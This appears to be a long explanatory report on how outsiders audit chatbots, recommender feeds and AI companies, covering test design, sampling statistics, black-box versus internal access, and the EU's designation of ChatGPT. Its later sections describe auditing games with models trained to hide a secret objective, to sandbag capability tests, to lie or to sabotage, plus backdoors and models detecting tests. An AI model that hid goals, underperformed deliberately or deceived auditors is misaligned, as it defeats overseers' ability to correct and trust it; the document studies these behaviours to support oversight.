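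Simulated users have their own problems, such as behaving in ways a real person wouldn't. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and finally at the hospital, while apparently still typing in real time. GPT-5 went along with it. The researchers treat this as a failure of the model, but the simulated user was also unrealistic.

The two human graders often disagreed. The correlation between their scores for particular behaviours was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Each agreed more with a third grader, GPT-5, than with the other human. That doesn't show GPT-5 was right, and an auditor should be wary of letting a model grade itself. The main findings here were the same whichever grader the team used.

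Better training for graders helps, but some disagreements are about what counts as a failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because its false alarm rate differed between racial groups. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk in each group. Both sides used the same data but defined fairness differently. An auditor testing a chatbot should therefore write down what counts as a harmful answer before reading any of the chatbot's answers.

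Memory is the least tested part of a realistic user. Many chatbots can draw on a person's earlier chats, so the closest equivalent of an old TikTok account is a chatbot account that the auditor has used in character for weeks. The auditor would ask the same question on that account and on a new one. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep each conversation separate, which also kept memory out of the test. They suspect that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions, but they couldn't test this.

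### The product and the model behind it

Most researchers test AI models through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but most people use an app or website, which has its own hidden instructions and features. To measure how much this matters, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes between March and May 2026. They used questions from nine standard tests and repeated each one five times.

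Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between that model and the previous version when both ran through the API. The ranking of the seven systems also changed. On a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but scored slightly lower than it on the website.

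The team then tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API, using published versions of the hidden instructions. For the five models with available instructions, the average gap, counting differences in either direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The researchers couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from differences between models. They had also turned off memory and, where possible, web search to make the comparison fair, so even their website results don't quite describe what most users get.

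The direction of the gap varies by model, so an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that the API always makes a model look better. In the study of delusional conversations, GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. An auditor with only API results would have concluded that the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was at least twice as large as the one website users saw. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both the API and the chat interface, and found more signs of hostility in the chat interface, although one might expect stricter safeguards there.

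Different AI products can also handle the same subject differently. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Auditors therefore can't infer much about a company's AI search from a good result for its chatbot.

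A sensible compromise is to run the full set of prompts through the API and a random sample of them through the app. If the results for that sample match, the full API results are probably a fair guide to the app. If they don't, the auditor should base claims about users on the app's results, even though the sample is smaller.

### Asking the same questions every day

Cen and colleagues designed their election study to detect changes in the models. Some of their questions had answers that the campaign shouldn't affect, such as how the US election process works. The answers to others, such as who would win, could change with the news. Eight of the models had no internet access, so the news couldn't explain a sudden, lasting change in their answers.

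The researchers found such sudden changes on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October 2024. The October change affected only GPT-4o and matched an update OpenAI had announced. The September changes had no known explanation. After 3 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often began its refusals to predict the result with an apology, which it hadn't typically done before.

The change on 3 September is puzzling because it affected models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Rival companies rarely update their models on the same day, and the researchers had requested fixed, dated versions of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers switched to a new version of Perplexity's model that day, so a change in their own software may have caused it. An auditor can test for this by including a model with public weights that runs on the auditor's own computer. If that model's answers also change,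 the fault is in the auditor's set-up.

Answers also varied from day to day when nothing seemed to have changed, even though the team had set the models to minimise randomness. The project cost about $45,000, including free credits from OpenAI and Google. It covered only APIs because chatbot apps limited the number of questions too strictly, and the team would have needed new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from affecting the answers.

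The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since tried daily questioning with far fewer questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. None of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive civic subjects, but some presented outdated information as current or gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A sample of 22 questions is better for finding kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

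An AI model's test results can change so much within two months that the earlier ones become misleading. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for GPT-5 from October 2025 with results from August for the same 14 scenarios. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had reversed. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but random variation is unlikely to explain so large a change.

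A repeated test measures change reliably only if it uses the same questions. The BBC's part of the news study found significant problems in 37% of answers, down from 51% in an earlier round. The answers probably did improve, but some of the fall may come from easier questions, because the new round included fewer fast-moving stories, which are harder for chatbots.

### Donated chats

Donated chat logs would help show what people really ask chatbots, which prompt samples can't. Developers publish some figures on how people use their chatbots, but outsiders can't check them. With logs from volunteers, an auditor could estimate how many conversations concern health, elections or a personal crisis, then weight the test results accordingly. A chat log also contains the full answer, whereas a TikTok viewing history doesn't include the videos themselves.

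Volunteers are still unlikely to be typical users. People with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them, so auditors who rely on donated logs could underestimate the problems that worry them most. Chats can also contain medical details, or secrets about friends who never agreed to take part. Researchers could reduce this privacy risk by grading conversations on the donor's computer and collecting only the scores, but then nobody could check the grading later.

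A log doesn't show why a model gave an answer, so to find out whether someone's history affected it, the auditor has to send the same question again from an account without that history. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that answers in real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions could differ from those of a model with no information about the user.

Researchers already use data on real searches to study how people use AI answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* examined a panel of users' searches and found that they clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to an AI Overview. If other users behave the same way, very few would notice when a cited page doesn't support a claim.

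### Agents and tools

An AI agent uses tools to act for its user, such as by searching the web or buying something, so an auditor has to grade what it does as well as what it writes. Tools also add new ways for a test to go wrong. Cen and colleagues gave three models access to Google Search, but their length limit often cut these models' answers off before the main point. The unfinished answers resembled each other, which made the models look more stable than they were.

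Shopping agents are easier to audit than marketplaces in one respect. Waldfogel couldn't see every quality that might affect a product's position on Amazon, but an auditor of a shopping agent can build a test shop, set every product's price and rating, and show the products in random order. If the agent buys one brand 70% of the time when the products are otherwise identical, the brand name must be affecting its choice. The auditor can then change one feature at a time to see what else affects it.

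The test shop has to look real, since a model may behave differently if it detects a test. The auditor should also use dedicated email accounts and payment cards, because an agent that makes a mistake on a live website could spend real money or write to real people.

### Why 3,000 clean answers aren't enough

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no dangerous answers. The calculation used for the 300 flight searches also gives an upper limit on the true failure rate *p* here:

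(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

After about 3,000 answers without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the chatbot fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such prompts. But a service that answers 10 million of them a day could still fail almost 10,000 times a day. After *n* answers without a failure, the 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million prompts.

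Sending that many prompts is affordable. Cen and colleagues made about 2.5 million requests to OpenAI's models for about $17,000. The main obstacle is grading the answers. At one minute each, a person would need 50,000 hours to grade 3 million answers. An automatic grader is much faster but may miss failures. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 answers with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below 0.2%.

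The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor sampled. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 comes from someone in a mental health crisis, and the chatbot answers half of these dangerously. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, and the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random prompts is 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. At 10 million prompts a day, this chatbot would give 5,000 dangerous answers a day to people in crisis.

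It would be much better to test the prompts from people in crisis separately. With 300 of them, the auditor would expect about 150 dangerous answers from this chatbot. If a safer chatbot gave none, the auditor could be 95% confident that it failed on fewer than 1% of such prompts, or gave at most about 100 dangerous answers a day. This test uses a tenth as many prompts and is far more informative about this risk. Vadlamani and colleagues make a related point about audits that average over every use of a model, since teachers and programmers use the same model in very different ways.

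Conversations raise the risk further. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, about 18% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one dangerous reply. The replies aren't independent, as the changing behaviour of GPT-4o and GPT-5 shows, so the auditor has to test whole conversations and count each as one observation.

None of this covers people who deliberately try to get round the safeguards. Auditors can imitate them by changing their prompts until one works, which is called red-teaming. One success proves that the failure is possible, but the number of successes doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet it. A fixed set of questions like Cen's can help estimate that frequency, but it can miss failures that only a deliberate search would find.

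The conclusion an auditor should draw from a small test depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose the law allows a failure rate of 0.1% and an auditor finds no failures in 300 prompts. The company passes if the law presumes compliance, because the auditor hasn't shown otherwise. But the same result isn't enough if the company has to prove compliance, because 300 clean answers are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes more sense for severe harms, because a presumption of compliance makes smaller tests easier to pass.

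### What answers reveal about training data

When a developer keeps its training data secret, an auditor can look for traces of the data in the model's answers. For example, in the second half of 2024, Gemini 1.0 Pro described Joe Biden as 80 years old, although he had turned 81 the previous November. The model had no internet access, so it had probably learned from text written in late 2022 or 2023. This doesn't prove that the training data ended then, because the model may also have been trained on newer articles and repeated the age that appeared more often.

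Word-for-word copying is stronger evidence. An auditor can turn off web search, give a model the first 50 words of a little-known article and ask it to continue. If the model produces the next 50 words exactly, the article or a copy of it was almost certainly in the training data. The result doesn't show whether the developer had permission to use the text or where it got it, since other sites may have copied the article. A failure to continue the text shows very little, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data and developers can add filters that block long quotations.

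A publisher can set up a better test before training. It invents 100 meaningless sentences, picks one at random, and posts it many times on its website. After the developer releases a new model, the publisher checks which of the 100 sentences the model predicts best. If the model wasn't trained on any of them, the published one would come first only 1% of the time, so the auditor knows the test's false-positive rate. But the publisher has to plan ahead and can't test older material this way. The test also works best with the model's word probabilities, which require grey-box access.

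Without planted text, auditors can compare how well a model predicts documents that may be in its training data with how well it predicts documents too recent to be there. But newer documents also discuss newer subjects, which alone may make them harder to predict. Tests of whether a model has memorised exam questions have a similar weakness. A model may do worse on newly written questions because the old ones were in its training data or because the new ones are harder.

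The links in a chatbot's answer suggest which pages the system found while preparing the answer, not which pages the developer used for training. A chatbot could cite a newspaper that was never in its training data, or learn a great deal from one that it never cites.

Outsiders have even less chance of working out the balance of the training data. Kulshrestha and colleagues could separate a bias in Twitter's search results from a bias in the available tweets because they had collected the tweets. An auditor who finds that a chatbot leans left doesn't have the training data to check against. The lean could come from that data, from people who rated the model's answers during later training, or from hidden instructions in the app.

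A model's answers may be inconsistent with each other. Many of the models in the election study refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues worked out implied forecasts from their answers to questions about exit polls. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 44% of all voters will say that life is getting better. If those were the only two groups, the implied vote share for Harris would be 60%, because 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44. Across many exit-poll questions, the same model's answers could imply a Harris win on one question and a Trump win on another. An auditor who had asked only one of the questions could have mistaken the answer for a fixed view, and might then have attributed it to the training data.

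## How much does an AI auditor lose without internal access?

An auditor who can only query an AI model loses little when measuring average results, such as whether a hiring model accepts men more often than women. The auditor loses much more when the developer may have tampered with the answers, or when the model has been trained to conceal what the auditor is looking for. In the best-known experiment on this question, the most useful inside information was probably the training data rather than the model's weights.

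### What each side argues

Casper and colleagues think black-box access is insufficient. Their first reason is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Auditors therefore pick prompts that seem relevant, and tend to miss failures nobody thought of. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could send millions of prompts without finding it.

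With the weights, an auditor can search for failures more systematically by calculating which small change to an input would push the model closer to one, making that change, and repeating. Without the weights, they have to use trial and error, or develop an attack on a public model and hope that it also works on the private one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on public models. This partly weakens their case for internal access, because it means outsiders can use some white-box methods.

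White-box access also lets an auditor train the model further. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and training on a few new examples can make the model reveal it. An auditor who can only chat with the model may never discover that knowledge.

In their most interesting example, an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for pandering, but with white-box access they can also train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no information to base its pandering on. This is stronger evidence than a set of conversations without pandering, but it isn't proof, because the classifier may be too simple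 to find information that is there.

The opposing paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, asks what each kind of access can prove. The same training data can produce very different models, depending on the training method and settings, and so can the same code. An auditor with all the documents but no way to query the model therefore can't say how it behaves. Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, and they give it four advantages:

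- It exposes few trade secrets and little private data.
- The auditor can test situations that haven't happened yet.
- The same test works on models built in different ways.
- Software is easy to question repeatedly, unlike the staff of a hiring department, who might also change their decisions during an audit.

The paper's claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice is too strong. A company can give auditors different answers from those it gives users, and some AI models can detect when they are being tested. The paper later lists manipulation as an unsolved problem.

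Cen and Alur also accept that black-box tests can miss problems. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists didn't discover until 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have questioned the weighting much earlier.

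The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both say that auditors should be able to query the model and that this is sometimes not enough. How much more an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools to include figures such as the share of each group that a tool selects, which an auditor can calculate from outputs alone. Casper and colleagues have the better argument when the claim is that a model has no backdoor, because that claim covers every possible input.

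Internal access doesn't fully replace outside testing. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that external researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in a developer's controlled tests.

### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested how far one of these resources can replace another. The auditors in the study were "probes", small neural networks trained on labelled examples to answer one audit question about another model. The study varied how much of the model a probe could access, how many queries it got, and how large it was, with size serving as a measure of computing power.

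The lowest level of access was the model's final answer, and the next added the numerical score or word probabilities behind it. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the steps of calculation between input and output, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers ran every combination of access level and number of queries 64 times and looked for combinations that did equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries matches one with full access and few queries, an auditor can trade one for the other.

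| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap in acceptance rates between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and larger probes |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | More access |
| Detect lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | Access to one hidden layer |

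For fairness, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points. More access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This is expected because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.

Ordinary statistics gives the same answer. If an auditor queries *n* people, half from each group, and the model accepts about half of each group, the standard error of the measured gap is

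√(0.25/(*n*/2) + 0.25/(*n*/2)) = 1/√*n*

This is 10 percentage points with 100 queries and 1 point with 10,000. An auditor who can run 10,000 queries has little reason to press for access to the model's weights.

In the second task, manipulation, the developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, when the auditor asks about an applicant whom a bank's model rejected, the bank returns the model's response to a similar applicant whom the model accepted with about the same confidence.

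The researchers scored each probe by how often it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the model's numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

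The layer nearest the input probably helped because it keeps more information about which applicant the response belongs to. But this task was especially hard for a black-box auditor because there was no second source to compare with. An auditor who can compare an official interface with the public website can often detect manipulation without seeing inside the model, as in the simulation by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues. The dishonest developer also supplied the hidden layers, which were real but belonged to the wrong applicant. Goyal and colleagues expect inventing believable layers to be harder than changing an answer, but they didn't test a developer who tried.

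The third task was to detect lies by four language models with public weights, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Users asked the models whether statements were true, and the models had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. The probes' input included the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions.

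| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer, the one closest to the output, raised probes' scores slightly more than using 30 times as many conversations did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The benefit of access also varied by model. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model. For that model, deeper layers also helped, and extra conversations could make up for missing layers.

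These scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user says they want to cause harm. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more conversations usually made these results slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise signs that a model had been told to lie, which wouldn't help with a model that lied for another reason. Auditors rarely have hundreds of labelled examples of the kind of lie that worries them, so 0.98 is close to a best case.

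The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs and invented data, so their numbers won't carry over to a modern chatbot. The researchers' main charts also show the best of 64 runs, chosen by its test score, but a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. The experiment gave access only as far as the hidden layers. It didn't test training the model further or reading its training data and documents, so it left out much of what Casper and colleagues ask for. The researchers also built each probe to find something they had already specified, while an auditor of a new model often doesn't know what to look for.

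### A model with a hidden objective

Auditing games test that harder situation. One group of researchers gives a model a secret flaw, and another group tries to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four teams investigated it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* traces dozens of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, to that single objective. The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, the software that grades an AI model's answers during training. The researchers had also trained the model to keep the objective secret.

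*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues attribute the teams' success to access to the weights and training data, and report that the team with only the ordinary programming interface failed.

This result is suggestive, but one team's failure could reflect its skill or luck. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. The teams couldn't play again because they now knew the answer.

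Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which translate activations into concepts that people can understand. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic called the interpretability tools and the data search "key to winning". It had used the same game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

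A 2026 repeat of the audit withheld the training data. Anthropic explained that the earlier interpretability tools had worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to that data. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences found the objective in 12% of runs. Agents with only conversation tools or an older interpretability method almost never found it. But Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that anyone with the training data can find the same flaw in seconds with a keyword search.

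In this game, the training data was far more useful than the activations. That supports the less-discussed part of Casper and colleagues' argument, about access to the material around a model. The advantage is probably smaller for real models. When researchers give a model a flaw by training it on documents that describe the flaw, those documents are easy to search for. If a model instead picks up a bad habit from thousands of ordinary examples, there may be no document that mentions it.

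### When outside tools did better

*AuditBench* repeated the exercise with many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

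| Additional tool | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied pieces of text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The white-box tools together did somewhat better than plain chat on the easiest group of models (46.9% against 40.2%), but worse on the models trained more effectively not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than about two points.

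One of the hidden behaviours was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Plain chat rarely exposed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

These results don't show that an ordinary user can audit a model as well as an insider. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also counts writing the start of the model's answer and switching off the chat format as black-box methods, because the auditor sees only text, but chatbot websites don't normally allow either. The best tools also used a second AI model to generate varied inputs. When agents were given text continuation without that help, they ignored it in two-thirds of runs.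 A skilled person might get more out of the white-box tools than the agents did. The agents also couldn't search the training data, which had mattered so much in the earlier game.

Another negative result came from Anthropic, which had AI agents make predictions about a model's behaviour, such as what had caused a coding error. Three tools for reading activations did no better than reading the transcripts, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

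In some cases, neither kind of access is enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test with two such models and three honest ones. After 160 hours of work, using conversations and some access to the models' activations, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly accused all three honest models. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got right by accusing every model.

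Training access was still useful, because training on one correct example of the task was enough to make both sandbagging models perform at their full ability. This sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be mainly needs to know its full ability, and training seems a good way to measure that. The game involved only one team of auditors, and the researchers had trained the models directly to underperform. A model that learned to underperform by accident might be easier to catch.

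A model is also harder to audit if it conceals its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent examined five models using Anthropic's normal pre-release methods. The auditors identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared the other two. These three models had not been trained to hide what they did.

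### What X's published code leaves out

Even a large disclosure can leave an auditor without the most important facts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the released code behind X's feed by starting with the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They ignored old code that the current feed no longer uses. They found 13 gaps in the release, where they could not trace a decision any further.

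The ranking score is a good example. It is a weighted sum of the predicted chances of each kind of engagement:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + …

The release contains the formula and names 30 weights, but every weight defaults to zero, which would give every post the same score. X sets the real weights elsewhere, and the release also omits the model that makes the predictions.

| What the code shows | What is missing | What an auditor still can't tell |
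|---|---|---|
| The software adds up weighted predictions | The real weights | Which kinds of engagement X rewards |
| The ranking model receives the author's verification status | The model | Whether paying for a blue checkmark increases reach |
| Grok can label posts as spam or low quality | Grok's instructions and the definitions of the labels | How often it mislabels legitimate posts |
| "Evergreen" posts can reach users by extra routes | The process that selects them | Who chooses these posts, and why |

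The 2023 release explicitly boosted people who paid for verification, multiplying their scores by four for followers and by two for everyone else. The code from 2025 either lacks these boosts or contains them only in parts that the feed has stopped using. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, so paying could now matter more than before, less, or not at all.

A black-box test could help settle this. An auditor could run many matched pairs of accounts, pay for verification on one account in each pair, publish similar posts from both, and compare how many people see them. Using the code to choose what to test and the test to measure the effect would be more informative than using either alone.

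Old code can also mislead auditors. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that the release doesn't define, all in 2023 code that the 2025 feed no longer uses. An auditor who didn't check this could accuse X of using rules it has abandoned.

More disclosure would fill some of the gaps, but even an auditor with Grok's weights and instructions might get a different label when running it again on the same post. To check a past decision, they would also need the label that X stored at the time. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published. In January 2026, X released a separate, rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse, so their findings may not describe the present feed.

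### Access without handing over the system

Companies resist giving auditors inside access because they fear leaks, but auditors can examine a model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors run their own tests on the developer's servers and get back only the results. Auditors could first write the tests on a mock model. The developer would still have to check the results before sending them, because some could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a way to settle disputes about particular requests.

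Auditors who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements, like those financial auditors sign, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

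The experiments suggest that auditors would also benefit from some smaller concessions that don't require handing over the weights. A developer could provide the activations from one layer, let auditors write the start of the model's answers, or offer a search tool for the training data that returns only short passages.

A platform could offer something similar for its ranking system by answering privacy-protected queries about relevance scores, which are its predictions of how well an item suits a user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform favours men when it chooses who sees a job advertisement. Watching the feed isn't enough, because who sees the advertisement also depends on who is online and what other advertisers are willing to pay. The auditor could instead submit the advertisement along with a group of 1,000 men and a group of 1,000 women. The platform would score each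 user for the advertisement and return only the share of each group above a cut-off, with a little random noise added to protect individuals.

This method of adding noise is called differential privacy. One person can change a group's share by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a little noise is enough to hide them. At a typical level of protection, its standard deviation would be √2/1,000, or about 0.14 points. The ordinary 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups could be as large as

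1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 4.4 percentage points

The privacy protection therefore adds almost no error to the auditor's results. With only 20 people in each group, the noise would rise to about 7 points, so the method suits questions about large groups. Repeated queries also reveal more about each person. To ask ten questions with the same overall protection, the auditor would need ten times as much noise on each answer, or about 1.4 points for the larger groups.

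Relevance scores would help auditors separate the effect of the platform's predictions from the effects of the pool of available items and users' choices. But the platform could return false scores, so the auditor should compare a sample of them with what real users see. If women get the same scores as men for an advertisement but rarely see it, the scores may be false, or a later step, such as the auction between advertisers, may be causing the difference.

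## Which audit rules could be carried over to AI companies?

The EU has already applied one set of audit rules to an AI company, OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks ChatGPT creates, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must also pay for a statutory audit every year. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to face these duties, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

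### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search features in the six months to March 2026, more than three times the DSA's threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to September. Both figures leave out people who only chat. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI confirmed to the news site Euractiv that it counts only search use.

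The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT meets this definition as a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this result because the law should look at what a service does, even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. The legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press that the label was problematic because only some of ChatGPT's features are search.

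Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users post. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would therefore have implied that a chatbot's answers are somebody else's content. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the Commission would have reached a different conclusion about a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is on X.

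The designation's effect on answers that ChatGPT writes without searching is less clear. Stan, citing reporting by Politico, says that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. MLex reports that a group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether splitting them would leave gaps.

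Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think chat could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks Article 34 requires a company to assess along with those of its service. Even if it doesn't, they argue, OpenAI has to assess how it designed and trained the model, because this affects the search answers too. Their comparison with Snapchat gives less support for including chat, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

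The argument for including chat seems stronger. The same model writes both chat and search answers, and a user who asks about an election may not notice whether it searched first. But no court has decided the question, and OpenAI could still dispute a broad reading. When The Next Web published *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, OpenAI hadn't publicly challenged the designation itself.

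### What a first audit could test

The public may not see the first audit report until spring 2028. OpenAI's first risk assessment is due by January 2027, the auditor then has about a year, and OpenAI has another three months to publish the report. Kirgis and colleagues saw GPT-5's behaviour in delusional conversations reverse within two months, so an auditor who tested ChatGPT only once during 2027 would have weak evidence about the rest of the year.

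Auditors could start by checking whether the pages that ChatGPT cites support what it says. Xu and colleagues checked this for Google's AI Overviews using trending searches, so they could not choose the mix of subjects. A statutory auditor can ask OpenAI for a random sample of real searches and draw extra ones about elections, health and self-harm, where mistakes matter most.

The auditor would also need to test both search and chat, and how ChatGPT chooses between them. Suppose the auditor asks 1,000 questions about how to vote. ChatGPT searches the web for 700 of them and gets 2% wrong, which is 14 answers. It answers the other 300 from what it learned in training and gets 6% wrong, which is 18 answers. An audit limited to search would report an error rate of 2%, when the rate across all 1,000 questions is 3.2%, and would miss more than half of the mistakes. OpenAI could also lower its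 measured error rate by making ChatGPT search less often for hard questions.

For news, Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, because the DSA names media pluralism among the rights at risk. An outsider can count which newspapers ChatGPT cites. An auditor with access to OpenAI's logs could also see which pages ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite. The auditor could then distinguish bias in the available pages from bias in ChatGPT's selection, as Kulshrestha and colleagues did for Twitter searches in 2015.

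An auditor could also test whether ChatGPT uses what it remembers about someone to choose sources. If it does, and if choosing sources counts as ranking, Article 38 would require an option without profiling. The auditor could use the same paired-account test as for a video feed, with chat histories in place of viewing histories, and ask each question many times.

OpenAI has also announced that it will let companies advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, so its advertising system belongs in the risk assessment. An auditor could ask for product advice on accounts with and without ads and check whether advertisers' products appear more often in the answers themselves.

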